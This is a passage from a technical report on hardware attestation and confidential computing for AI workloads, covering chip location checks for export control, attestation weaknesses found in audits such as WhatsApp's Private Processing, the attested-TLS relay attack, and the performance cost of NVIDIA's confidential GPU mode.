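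The landmark also has to be where its owner says it is and report times accurately. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

### Why real networks make the limit loose

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York passes through Stockholm and Munich and covers 11,050 km instead of 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. A round trip of that length from a landmark in Seoul would show only that the chip was within 35,600 km, which could be anywhere on Earth.

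Better connections give useful results. IAPS took published ping times to Osaka of 4.665 milliseconds from Tokyo and 24.24 milliseconds from Shanghai. It treated them as one-way times, which gives maximum distances of 933 km and 4,848 km. Ping tools normally report round trips, so the true maximums may be half as large. Either way, only the Tokyo time is short enough to rule out a location in China.

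Landmarks can estimate a chip's location more closely if they are calibrated with the times messages normally take between known places. The *Location Verification for AI Chips* note cites research that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe, with similar results using 450 in the United States. But these estimates assume normal traffic, which a cheater can alter. If 5 milliseconds usually means 250 km, a chip 500 km away on a direct private fibre could look half as far. IAPS estimates that leasing such a fibre over the 100 km or so from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland would cost $7,800–117,000 a month.

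Adding delays can also mislead an estimate. IAPS cites tests in which delays shifted a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A strict time limit defeats both tricks because it already assumes a perfect fibre and rejects any late reply, but it also rejects more chips that are where their owners say they are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that satellite links, or landmarks on satellites, might make timing more accurate and secure.

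### Exporters and diverted chips

Timing suits exporters best because they mainly need to show that a chip is outside forbidden territory. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip passes if no forbidden territory lies within its distance limit. Country-level precision is usually enough, and IAPS thinks a few dozen landmarks could cover the world. Chips near the border of a forbidden territory need finer precision. For example, to distinguish Gdańsk from Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply in less than about a millisecond.

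Buyers and resellers are the likely cheats, and they may be well funded and sometimes backed by a state. Exporters are tempted to avoid finding out about cheating, since they have already made the sale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" in this way.

Even so, timing looks like a good way to find suspicious cases. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, whose team at the research centre CSET compared five kinds of location check. The team recommended only physical inspections and timing, because only those were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. A rudimentary version already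 exists for the H100, and a Reuters report in The Standard described optional NVIDIA software that uses the same principle. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected, so timing checks can't detect a diversion during shipping or storage. A missing response is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest also asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24–48 hours. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Honest owners would have to remove working chips, but data centres already remove chips that fail. One centre with 1,056 GPUs replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

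A chip can also serve the wrong customer without leaving the approved country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A timing check would show the same location in both cases, so the exporter would still have to find out who was using the chip.

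### Tying a machine to a known data centre

Even with a limit of 1 km, a buyer couldn't tell whether a machine was in a guarded data centre or in a flat across the road. This matters for private inference because Intel and AMD don't claim that their TEEs can withstand physical tampering. Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks that insert a device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Attacks of this kind have extracted attestation keys.

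The method uses a second security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), to link a rented machine to a cloud company's data centre. Many servers have a TPM, which is separate from the main processor. It records which software the server loaded and signs the record. If the cloud company certifies the TPM's key, the signature shows that the TPM belongs to that company.

As with the CPU and GPU, two separate reports would not be enough. An operator could run the hospital's virtual machine in a basement and redirect the TPM requests to a genuine server at Google. Rezabek and colleagues therefore put a hash of the TPM's public signing key, *q*, in the processor's report. In simplified form, the two signatures are:

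*s*₁ = Sign(*k*, *m* ‖ *n* ‖ Hash(*q*))

*s*₂ = Sign(*r*, *m*′ ‖ *n*)

Here *k* is the processor's signing key and *r* is the private key that matches *q*. The fingerprints in the two reports are *m* and *m*′, and *n* is the customer's nonce. The customer accepts the pair only if:

- *s*₁ traces back to Intel and *s*₂ to the cloud company;
- the hash in the first report matches the key that signed the second;
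- the fingerprints agree on the software that both reports cover;
- both reports contain the new nonce.

The fingerprints alone can't identify a machine, since two servers with the same software have the same fingerprints. The cloud company's certificate does that.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the customer rents. On an ordinary virtual machine, the TPM is software run by the cloud company, so the customer relies on the company to operate it honestly. A customer who rents a whole server can use a physical TPM, with a signing key that works only if the server started with approved software. This also protects against a tampered host system. Rezabek and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls all the host's software can't pass off a machine elsewhere as one in the data centre, as long as the hardware is sound and nobody has physically interfered with it.

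They built a prototype with Intel's TDX on Google's cloud and ran each step 500 times. A full check took about 0.6 seconds with a software TPM. For a whole server, the steps add up to closer to two seconds, although the machine can prepare both reports at once. Both checks are fast enough to run once at the start of a session. Of the five cloud companies they compared, only Google fully supported both versions. AMD's TEE doesn't yet record enough about software loaded after launch for the method to work. The prototype also covers only the CPU, so a customer renting accelerators would still need proof that the GPUs belong to the same unit.

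Simpler versions leave out the check on the host's software. In Intel's scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, the cloud company signs a statement that a particular processor is in its inventory. Google offers a public register, and Flashbots, a blockchain company where most of the Proof of Cloud researchers work, has added a check against it to its verification software. The software takes the processor's identifier from the attestation report and looks it up to see whether the machine is Google's. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows developers how to do the same. The check works only for machines at Google, but customers can use it now.

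An alliance of companies is building a register that covers other hosts. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that the alliance checked its first five machines, at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, in a joint session at a conference. This is a useful start, but most buyers will use machines that aren't on the register.

### Who needs a guarded building

The people most likely to need evidence of a chip's location are those who don't deal with the cloud company themselves. A genomics firm knows where it rents its servers, but its customers have to take the firm's word for it. Knowing only the country doesn't help those customers. They need to know which company controls access to the servers, and the exact address matters less.

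In Rezabek and colleagues' scenario, the likely cheat is the service's operator, who could keep a machine at home, extract its keys and read everything customers send. The risk is greatest with anonymous sellers, who have little reputation to lose. The researchers assume that a large cloud company wouldn't attack its own servers, because it would lose far more business than the attack was worth. That seems reasonable for most customers, but the method doesn't help anyone who suspects the cloud company itself.

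Proving a chip's location also depends on good records. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) warns that if a dishonest data centre operator removed a registered machine from the building, it could keep passing location checks until its endorsement expired or the cloud company updated its inventory. Timing measurements might reveal a move to another country, but not one across town. Short-lived endorsements and regular rack inspections would reduce the risk.

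### Keeping data in the right country

The hospital may care about Frankfurt because a law or contract requires it to process patient records in a particular country or region (known as data residency). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests verified chip locations could help cloud customers confirm they are following local data laws.

Country-level precision is enough in principle, but in central Europe it requires a very fast reply. If a landmark in Frankfurt gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the machine must be within about 500 km. That rules out America and Asia, but not Switzerland, which is outside the EU and almost entirely within that distance. Ruling out Switzerland takes a reply within about 2.5 milliseconds, and supporting a promise that the data stays in Germany takes one within about 1.3, because France is only about 130 km away. A machine in Frankfurt could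 reply that fast on a good connection, but one in Hamburg would need a landmark closer to it.

In this case, the provider is the party likely to cheat. IAPS notes that researchers designed most timing schemes with such a provider in mind, one that moves customers' data abroad to save money despite its contracts. This kind of provider has much less to gain than a chip smuggler and would lose customers if they found out, so it probably wouldn't lease private fibre to defeat a landmark's timing check. The hospital could also run the landmark itself, on a server in Frankfurt, so it wouldn't have to trust anyone else's.

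The TPM's certificate can supply the missing precision, since it often includes the cloud region and zone. The hospital still has to rely on the cloud company's statement, but it can use timing to check whether that statement is plausible. Some customers would rather not reveal these details to everyone who checks their service. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that the virtual machine could compare the two reports itself and release only a yes or no. For data residency, that answer would also have to cover the region.

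Neither method shows where copies of the data go. A machine in Frankfurt can pass both checks and still send its nightly backup to Virginia. The hospital therefore also needs to control what leaves the TEE and where the decryption keys are.

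## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

Suppose the hospital's software asks the machine in Frankfurt for an attestation report, and the report passes every check. The hospital would like to conclude that nobody can keep its patient records. That follows only if five premises hold:

1. The hardware is sound, so nobody outside the TEE can read its memory or sign reports with its key.
2. The report covers everything that affects how the machine behaves.
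3. The approved fingerprints belong to software that somebody competent has reviewed.
4. That software does what it should, including discarding the records.
5. The hospital's connection ends inside the machine that produced the report.

If premise *i* fails with probability *f*ᵢ, the chance that all five hold is at least:

1 − (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + *f*₄ + *f*₅)

If the hospital has a 5% doubt about each premise, it can count on only a 75% chance that all of them hold. Perfect hardware would raise that to 80%, so a buyer gains most by working on whichever premise is most doubtful. If a premise is false, the report is poor evidence that the provider didn't keep the records, but that doesn't mean the provider kept them.

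### Flaws in the hardware

People with physical access to a machine have defeated Intel's and AMD's current TEEs. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic and proposes giving customers better evidence of who controls the machine. As in Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for its processor, and the customer's software checks that certificate against the attestation evidence. A machine in somebody's flat would fail this check, even if its owner had stolen the chip's signing key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to that chip.

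Unlike Intel's scheme, this one also works with AMD's processors and, in emulation, with Arm's. On an Intel TDX machine it added about 5 milliseconds to each check. An organisation that sells a machine can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker. However, Sakurai assumes that the organisation guards its buildings and buys hardware that nobody has tampered with. The customer therefore relies somewhat less on the chip but has to trust the organisation.

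Some attacks require no physical access to the machine. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), an essay on a security engineer's blog, cites research that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an encrypted virtual machine without breaking any cryptography. The essay attributes such flaws to reusing designs outside their original purpose. Intel built SGX for desktop computers, where it protected films and similar content from the machine's only user. In a cloud, customers who don't trust each other may share parts of one processor, and the provider controls everything around the TEE. This mismatch is a good reason to expect more such flaws, even in the newer designs that protect whole virtual machines.

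The customer's software also has to reject outdated firmware. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch. According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the system initially relied on the version number that the firmware reported about itself, so old firmware with a known flaw could have passed as up to date. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, now takes the number from AMD's signed certificate, and the app rejects any version below a minimum.

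This was one of 28 issues in the audit, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and published its reasons.

### Inputs that the report leaves out

Two more of WhatsApp's problems came from data that the machine loaded without measuring it. One was a settings file, which the system read after taking the fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have added a setting that made the system load extra code, for example to log every message, without changing the fingerprint. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain and blocks the dangerous ones by name.

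The other was a set of tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The host machine supplies these tables, so whoever controlled the host could have listed fake devices and gained access to the protected memory. Meta wrote its own start-up program to verify the tables, and any tampering now changes the fingerprint.

Trail of Bits recommends either measuring each input or treating it as hostile. This is hard to do thoroughly because a virtual machine gets so many inputs from its host. The company thinks tests with malicious inputs and misbehaving components would have caught many of the issues, and it expects other TEE systems to have similar ones. Miller advises volunteer auditors to look for the same kind of gap, where the host could change what runs without changing the attestation.

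Kang and his colleagues audited six TEE-based systems for AI inference and found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification could pass with an unapproved model. In others, nobody had checked the settings for generating text, or nothing showed that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same request. In the earlier formula, *y* = *C*(*W*, *S*, *x*), these checks covered the code *C* but not always the weights *W* or the settings *S*.

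Six systems is a small sample, but these failures undermine the claim customers are most likely to pay for, that a particular model produced the answer. Before buying, the hospital should ask the provider to show where each of the five items in the formula appears in the signed evidence.

### Fingerprints of software that nobody has read

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, by the security company CENSUS, describes a test of Intel's TDX with NVIDIA's H100 on Google's cloud. The basic isolation and attestation worked as intended. But the attestation report included a fingerprint of the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and the source code for that firmware wasn't available, so a customer could confirm that the firmware hadn't changed, but not that it was safe. CENSUS also found that customers had to trust extra services run by the vendors and had no way to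 revoke keys stored inside the virtual machine.

If the source code is public, a reproducible build can connect it to the fingerprint, because anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same fingerprint. But small differences between computers can change the compiled file. Meta has made progress towards reproducible builds for Private Processing, but Trail of Bits says full reproducibility is still difficult.

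Public logs add a record of what a company has approved. Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute in such a log and gives researchers a virtual copy of the system to test. Its devices connect only to servers whose fingerprints match a log entry. Apple could still publish a bad build, but it couldn't secretly use one on a single customer and then deny that the build existed. Logging suits services that change often, because customers can't realistically review a security patch before the provider installs it. But it deters abuse only if somebody reads the entries, and if a customer's data has already leaked, the log can only provide evidence for a lawsuit.

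A company that keeps its code secret can't fully use either method. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes two signed certificates instead. For the first, a TEE compiles the source code and signs (*h*, *b*), where *h* is the hash of the source and *b* is the fingerprint of the compiled program. For the second, a TEE runs automated checks on the same source and signs (*h*, *v*), where *v* is the result. Because both certificates contain *h*, a customer who sees *b* in an attestation report knows, without seeing the code, that the program was compiled from code whose checks gave result *v*.

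The prototype ran on Intel's SGX and used Bandit, which scans Python code for common security mistakes. Such a scanner might well pass a program that deliberately copied patient records to an outside log. Imamura's design also allows stronger checks, such as AI code review and mathematical proofs, but the customer would still need to know what each check can miss.

### Approved software that misbehaves

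Even public, reviewed software can fail, as it did at NEAR AI in November. A reviewer checking for prompt leaks has to notice every way the code could leak them, including ways that need an unusual sequence of requests. A mathematical proof can rule out a kind of behaviour for every run its assumptions cover.

Verity, one of two designs in the Confine project by Kang and his colleagues, is a service written with verification in mind. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. The proofs show that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the service returns it through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. They also cover how the service reuses private memory.

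Bastion works on existing software without changing it. The team proved that the compiled version of llama2.c, a deliberately simple program for running Llama 2 models, can't create, change or delete files and can write only to one private channel. The proof works for any weights in the layout of Llama-2-7B, so a customer with a fine-tuned version wouldn't need a new proof.

Commercial services mostly run larger models with much more complicated software, and Confine hasn't shown that its methods can handle that. Bastion also needs a proof or review of whatever receives data from the private channel. Both designs rely on attestation to show that the proven program is the one running, so they strengthen the fourth premise but don't reduce the hospital's doubts about the hardware.

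Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) study the connections between components. Their system, Cerisier, lets researchers write computer-checked proofs about programs that combine trusted code, untrusted code and code that becomes trusted only after attestation. Private inference is one such combination, involving a customer's app, a reseller and a TEE.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

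Apps normally connect to servers through TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. A connection begins with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which the two sides agree on keys for encrypting the data. Some services add attestation by putting the attestation report into the handshake, but the machine then has to sign the report before those keys exist.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker intercepts the hospital's request for a report, passes it to a genuine TEE and sends the TEE's valid report back. The hospital's software accepts the report and encrypts the patient records for the attacker's machine.

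Designers have tried to prevent this by including something from the connection in the signed report, such as the client's random number or the server's public key. Sardar and his co-workers tested seven of these methods with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, and found attacks on all seven.

The attacker just has to pass messages along if the report includes only the client's random number, but also needs the server's private key if the report includes the matching public key. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a database of security flaws, lists theft of that private key as a condition for the attack on CoCoS, one of the affected products. Private inference also puts a public key in the report, so its protection depends on the private key never leaving the TEE.

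SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presented the finding as a threat to the whole technology. Van Lare (2026) replied in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the fault lies in how these designs tie the report to the connection, and that the hardware and the reports still work. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but he is right that the researchers assumed the hardware was sound and didn't break it.

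One remedy is to attest after the handshake. Both sides calculate a value *e* from the handshake they have just completed, and the TEE includes it in the signature. In simplified form:

*s* = Sign(*k*, *m* ‖ *n* ‖ *e*)

An attacker in the middle has one connection to the hospital and another to the TEE. The two connections have different values of *e*, so the TEE's report doesn't match the hospital's connection. Sardar knows of no attacks on this method.

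Van Lare prefers to verify the TEE first, give it a secret, and use that secret to set up the connection. This can also work, but only if the secret reaches the right machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a third option, in which the TEE attests that it generated the server's half of the key exchange for the current connection.

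Several developers have already changed their designs. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues report in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (2026) that Cocos AI and Privasys now attest after the handshake, but that Edgeless Systems' Contrast and WhatsApp's Private Processing were still vulnerable in late November. Their document is an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force hasn't adopted, but some of the affected companies have published security advisories confirming flaws in their own products.

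WhatsApp's case also shows that this premise is hard to audit. Trail of Bits noticed that attestation reports contained no random number from the client, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could reuse its report indefinitely. Meta fixed this by adding the client's TLS random number, one of the seven methods that failed Sardar's test. The auditors hadn't used formal methods and didn't find the relay attack. Meta's later specification uses a separate random number and the server's public key, but that combination also failed.

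### Which opponents current hardware can resist

Not every user needs all five premises to hold against the same attacker. Ansari divides attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. For the uses in this report, the second group is mainly criminals. The table gives a judgement for each use, assuming that the provider has fixed the software and connection problems described above.

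| Use | Likely opponent | Is current hardware good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking which model answered or how many tokens it produced | A provider trying to save money | Yes, on servers in a large cloud company's building |
| Keeping prompts from the provider's staff | A careless or curious provider | Yes, on the same condition |
| Keeping prompts from intruders | Criminals working over a network | Partly, depending on the software inside the TEE |
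| Sending secrets to an anonymous seller's machine | A criminal who owns the machine | No |
| Finding diverted chips | Smugglers, sometimes with state support | Yes, for deciding what to inspect |
| Verifying a treaty between rival states | A state | No |

Attestation is most reliable when the provider rents servers from a separate cloud company, because the provider can't easily get at the machines and the cloud company has little reason to attack them on its behalf. Flashbots says that for a company with a cloud contract, "the physical-access gap barely matters", because the company can trust the cloud's security and sue if something goes wrong. Most of the failures the audits found were in software and protocols, which providers can fix without new chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested inference as achievable in the near term because the hardware is already in production and the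 remaining work is in the AI products.

A provider with its own data centre is a harder case. If it extracted one chip's key, it could sign false reports about many answers, so one successful attack might be worth its cost. An ownership certificate wouldn't help, because the provider would be vouching for its own building. The hospital would again rely on the contract and the provider's reputation, though to cheat, the provider would have to commit deliberate fraud rather than just break a promise about storage.

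The economics are different for smuggled chips because each has its own key. To fake the locations of 10,000 chips, a smuggler would have to extract 10,000 keys or find some other trick that works for all of them. A state might still pay for that, so a passed check shouldn't end an investigation when there are other grounds for suspicion.

A TEE is worth having against criminals who break in over a network, even if it sometimes fails, because it reduces the amount of software that can expose a prompt. But a valid attestation report alone isn't enough reason for customers to send secrets to an anonymous seller's machine.

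The value of a TEE also depends on what the customer would do without it. The hospital would otherwise send the provider readable records, so even imperfect private inference is an improvement. WhatsApp users already have end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read its messages. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write that this encryption helps provide "mathematical guarantees". If an AI summarizes those messages in a TEE, their privacy depends on all five premises. Most users may accept that for convenience, but a journalist trying to keep messages from a government probably shouldn't.

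For treaties, Ansari judges that attestation able to resist a state with physical access still needs research and development. He argues that the hardware should have to reveal tampering but need not be unbreakable. International nuclear inspectors similarly use seals, cameras and visits to make cheating likely to be detected. Hardware that responds to tampering already existed in the late 1990s, when IBM sold a security module that erased its keys if someone opened or drilled into the case.

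Tamper evidence suits a treaty because inspectors aim to discover a violation in time to respond. It is much less useful to the hospital, which would learn of the tampering after somebody had read its records and has no right to send anyone to look at the seals. Even for treaties, the complete system doesn't exist yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that an agreement to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites.

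## What developers and cloud providers would have to do

Current chips are good enough for most of the commercial uses in the table above. Most of the remaining work is for the companies that run the chips, rent them out or build services on them. That work has five steps, and the early ones are useful even to a company that goes no further.

| Step | Who acts | Benefit | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
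| Checking one's own fleet | Whoever operates the chips | Reveals altered firmware and fake chips | Evidence that outsiders can rely on |
| Selling confidential machines | Cloud companies | Customers can keep data from the cloud's staff | Evidence for the customers' own users |
| Showing attestations to customers | Companies that build AI services | Users can check the software before sending data | A record of each job |
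| Issuing workload receipts | The same companies, and the authors of the software that runs models | Evidence about a single answer or bill | Evidence that no receipt is missing |
| Full compute accounting | Data-centre owners and chip makers | Evidence that nobody ran a large hidden job | Most of the hardware, and a tested procedure |

### Checking one's own fleet

A company with thousands of accelerators has its own reasons to check them, such as finding outdated firmware. NVIDIA's tool for this, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. It is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and NVIDIA promotes it mainly as a way to keep chips running and within their power budget. The operator installs a small open-source program on each server. The program sends readings of power, temperature, utilisation and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service,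 which flags chips likely to fail.

Fleet Intelligence also includes attestation. Once a day or on demand, the agent collects signed measurements from each GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation service compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or fail. The operator can download the results for the whole fleet. Attestation through Fleet Intelligence works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100 but not attest it, although the H100 supports other attestation methods.

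The hospital's provider could hand over a report showing that every GPU passed, but the hospital shouldn't rely on it much. The provider decides which servers to enrol, and a pass is no evidence of what the chip was doing. The utilisation readings would be more useful for compute accounting, but they go through ordinary software on a server that the provider controls, so they are little better as evidence than the provider's own logs.

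When NVIDIA announced the service, it stressed that using it was optional and that the agent could read a GPU's settings but not change them. It also said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. These assurances make the tool easier to accept, but an operator with something to hide can leave it off.

Operators do have a good reason to start with private checks, because a false failure can be very expensive. The Trusted Computing Group warns that large AI machines need nearly every component working, and that one wrong result could condemn hardware worth millions. If a healthy chip fails its check with probability *f*, the chance that all *N* chips in a healthy cluster pass is:

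(1 − *f*)^*N*

If an operator checks 1,000 chips once a day and 0.1% of checks wrongly fail a working chip, the chance of a day without a false alarm is only 37%. At a false-failure rate of 0.001%, it is 99%. The operator can find and fix these errors in private before any customer's access to a service depends on the result.

### Selling confidential machines

To sell confidential machines, a cloud company has to turn on the processors' TEEs, put its GPUs in confidential mode and let customers request the attestation reports. In a survey cited by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. The survey was by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology. It wasn't specific to AI, so the share using confidential computing on accelerators may be much lower.

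Confidential computing in the cloud has at least one large customer, Apple. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) reports that Apple's Private Cloud Compute now also runs on Google's cloud with NVIDIA's confidential computing. On those servers, Apple's users still depend on Apple for the software but not for the chips.

Published estimates of how much confidential mode slows AI work range from about 1% to more than 100%. Many come from companies that sell the technology, including NVIDIA (*Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*), the start-up Confidential.ai (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*) and Tinfoil, which sells private inference (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested the older H200 with a small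 model.

| Measured by | Accelerator | Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Inference, optimised software | 1–7.5% less throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | Inference, optimised software | About 1–3% less throughput |
| The same | B200 | Inference, unmodified software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Inference, unmodified software | 30% to over 100% more time per token |
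| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Inference, up to 64 requests at once | 35–63% less throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | Training, 16-bit numbers | About 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Training | 18–32% less throughput |

The spread has a fairly simple explanation. The GPU does arithmetic as fast as before, but every command from the CPU now has to go through an encrypted channel. On a single B200, that adds about 12 microseconds per command. The popular program vLLM sends about 185 commands each time the model writes one more token for the requests it is handling, so the expected delay is:

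185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In the Confidential.ai test, which ran eight requests at once, the step took 4.51 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode, about 50% longer. The researchers expect the penalty to fall towards 15% with the larger batches common in commercial services, because the same delay is spread over more work.

Engineers can remove most of this delay by recording the sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it. In an artificial test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. A second delay comes from reading each new token back from the GPU. Normally the CPU prepares the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait. Moving the copy to a separate worker program, along with other patches, brought the loss on one GPU below 1%. That result was for a different model from the one that had lost 34–39%.

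In mid-2026 these changes were not yet standard in the main programs for running models, so a cloud company that rents out bare confidential machines leaves its customers to make the changes themselves. This also helps explain why the earlier estimates of 20% and less than 5% disagree. A buyer should ask which software version produced the seller's figure.

Training slows down more than inference because the GPUs exchange a lot of data, and encrypting that traffic takes time that software can't recover. Verma and Drean found the largest throughput losses, 30–32%, in LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights. LoRA involves less computation per step, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. If the hospital's 1,344 chip-hours were for LoRA fine-tuning, a 30% loss would raise them to 1,920. If they were for well-configured inference, a 3% loss would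 raise them to only 1,386.

**Jobs across many chips.** On Blackwell, confidential mode covers up to eight GPUs in one server, which is enough for most of the users discussed here. In the Confidential.ai test, four GPUs served a 229-billion-parameter model at a loss of about 1.5%.

Confidential mode is harder to use for jobs that span several servers. Network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data moving between servers has to pass through both servers' CPUs on the slow encrypted path. The researchers did not measure how much this slows jobs down. NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends the encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs. A new standard, TDISP, would allow network cards and GPUs to join the TEE directly, but the tested systems don't support it yet.

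**Maintenance.** Cloud companies often use live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server, so they can repair the first server without interrupting the customer. This is difficult with a TEE because the host can't read the memory it has to move. *Innovate with Confidential Computing* (Kolga and Lo, 2025) announced live migration on Google's cloud for machines that use AMD's SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. Customers get weaker evidence from those machines because Google's attestation for them relies on a TPM that Google itself runs in software. The announcement doesn't extend to confidential GPUs. Without live migration, a provider would have to schedule interruptions or keep spare machines ready.

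**Debugging.** Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's detailed profiling and some of its timers, because precise timings could leak data. Engineers have to rely on CPU-side measurements and total throughput instead. Software that times several ways of running a calculation to pick the fastest can get negative values in confidential mode. Developers will be tempted to switch the protection off while they look for a fault. Phala's breach shows the risk of letting production traffic reach a machine in that state, so test machines should never hold customers' data or the keys to it.

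Many cloud services use Kubernetes to manage containers across many servers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session with full control inside a confidential virtual machine. The TEE blocks access from the host machine, but the administrator gets in through the customer's own management software. They propose giving decryption keys only to the application, after a separate check of its fingerprint, and disabling the functions that copy out the application's memory.

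*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes another safeguard, in which each server compares a container's fingerprint with a signed list before running it. Kubernetes can then request an unapproved container but can't make the server run it. The design works with the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It still relies on the building's owner not to tamper with the hardware.

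### Relying on the chip maker's service

NVIDIA's attestation service saves cloud companies from having to build their own, but it also makes them depend on NVIDIA every day. Although they can run the verifier themselves, Intel notes that the local version still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A data centre with no internet connection therefore can't complete the check.

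NVIDIA says attestation usually happens once, when a machine starts. If so, an outage at NVIDIA would not affect running machines but could prevent new ones from receiving their keys. NVIDIA also collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU that uses its service, information that some operators may not want their supplier to have.

Google Cloud customers who don't want Google to check its own machines can use Intel's verification service at no charge, if the machines use Intel's TDX. Intel is separate from the cloud company, but it also makes the processor being checked. In the design by Trask and colleagues, each participant verifies the reports itself, so nobody has to accept another party's verdict. In their trial with Google, however, Google's services did the verification.

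Common attestation formats reduce the work for everyone. Google issues its attestation results in a format from the Internet Engineering Task Force, and a customer can use those results to unlock data stored at Amazon. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026) mentions work on aligning attestation with the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives draft guidance on protecting data in cloud workloads. The public comment period closed in July.

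A shared format makes a report easier to read, but the customer still needs to know what the fingerprints represent. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) cites national cybersecurity agencies that consider open-source firmware as necessary as standard protocols, but CENSUS found that the firmware source was unavailable on the Google system it tested.

### Showing attestations to customers

Suppose a small company rents confidential machines from a cloud company to sell private inference to the hospital. The cloud company has done what it needs to, but the hospital still can't tell what the small company's software does.

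Developers first have to make their builds reproducible by fixing the version of every component and removing anything that varies between builds, such as the date. They then publish the fingerprint of each release as a reference value, preferably in a public log. The fingerprint should cover the settings and a hash of the model's weights, because auditors found that fingerprints elsewhere omitted them.

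Next, they encrypt the weights and any other secrets, and put the decryption keys in a key broker, a separate service that releases a key only to a machine whose attestation report passes. NVIDIA has published a reference design that does this with open-source software, so they don't have to invent their own.

The *Weight Custody Manifest*, a proposed open standard for key release, is meant for developers who let customers run a model on the customers' own servers, and it protects the weights from the customer. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released it in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange much like the one in private inference. The program that will run the model sends the broker a fresh attestation report containing a new encryption key, along with a GPU report if the developer requires one. If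 the evidence passes, the broker encrypts the key that decrypts the weights so that only that program can open it.

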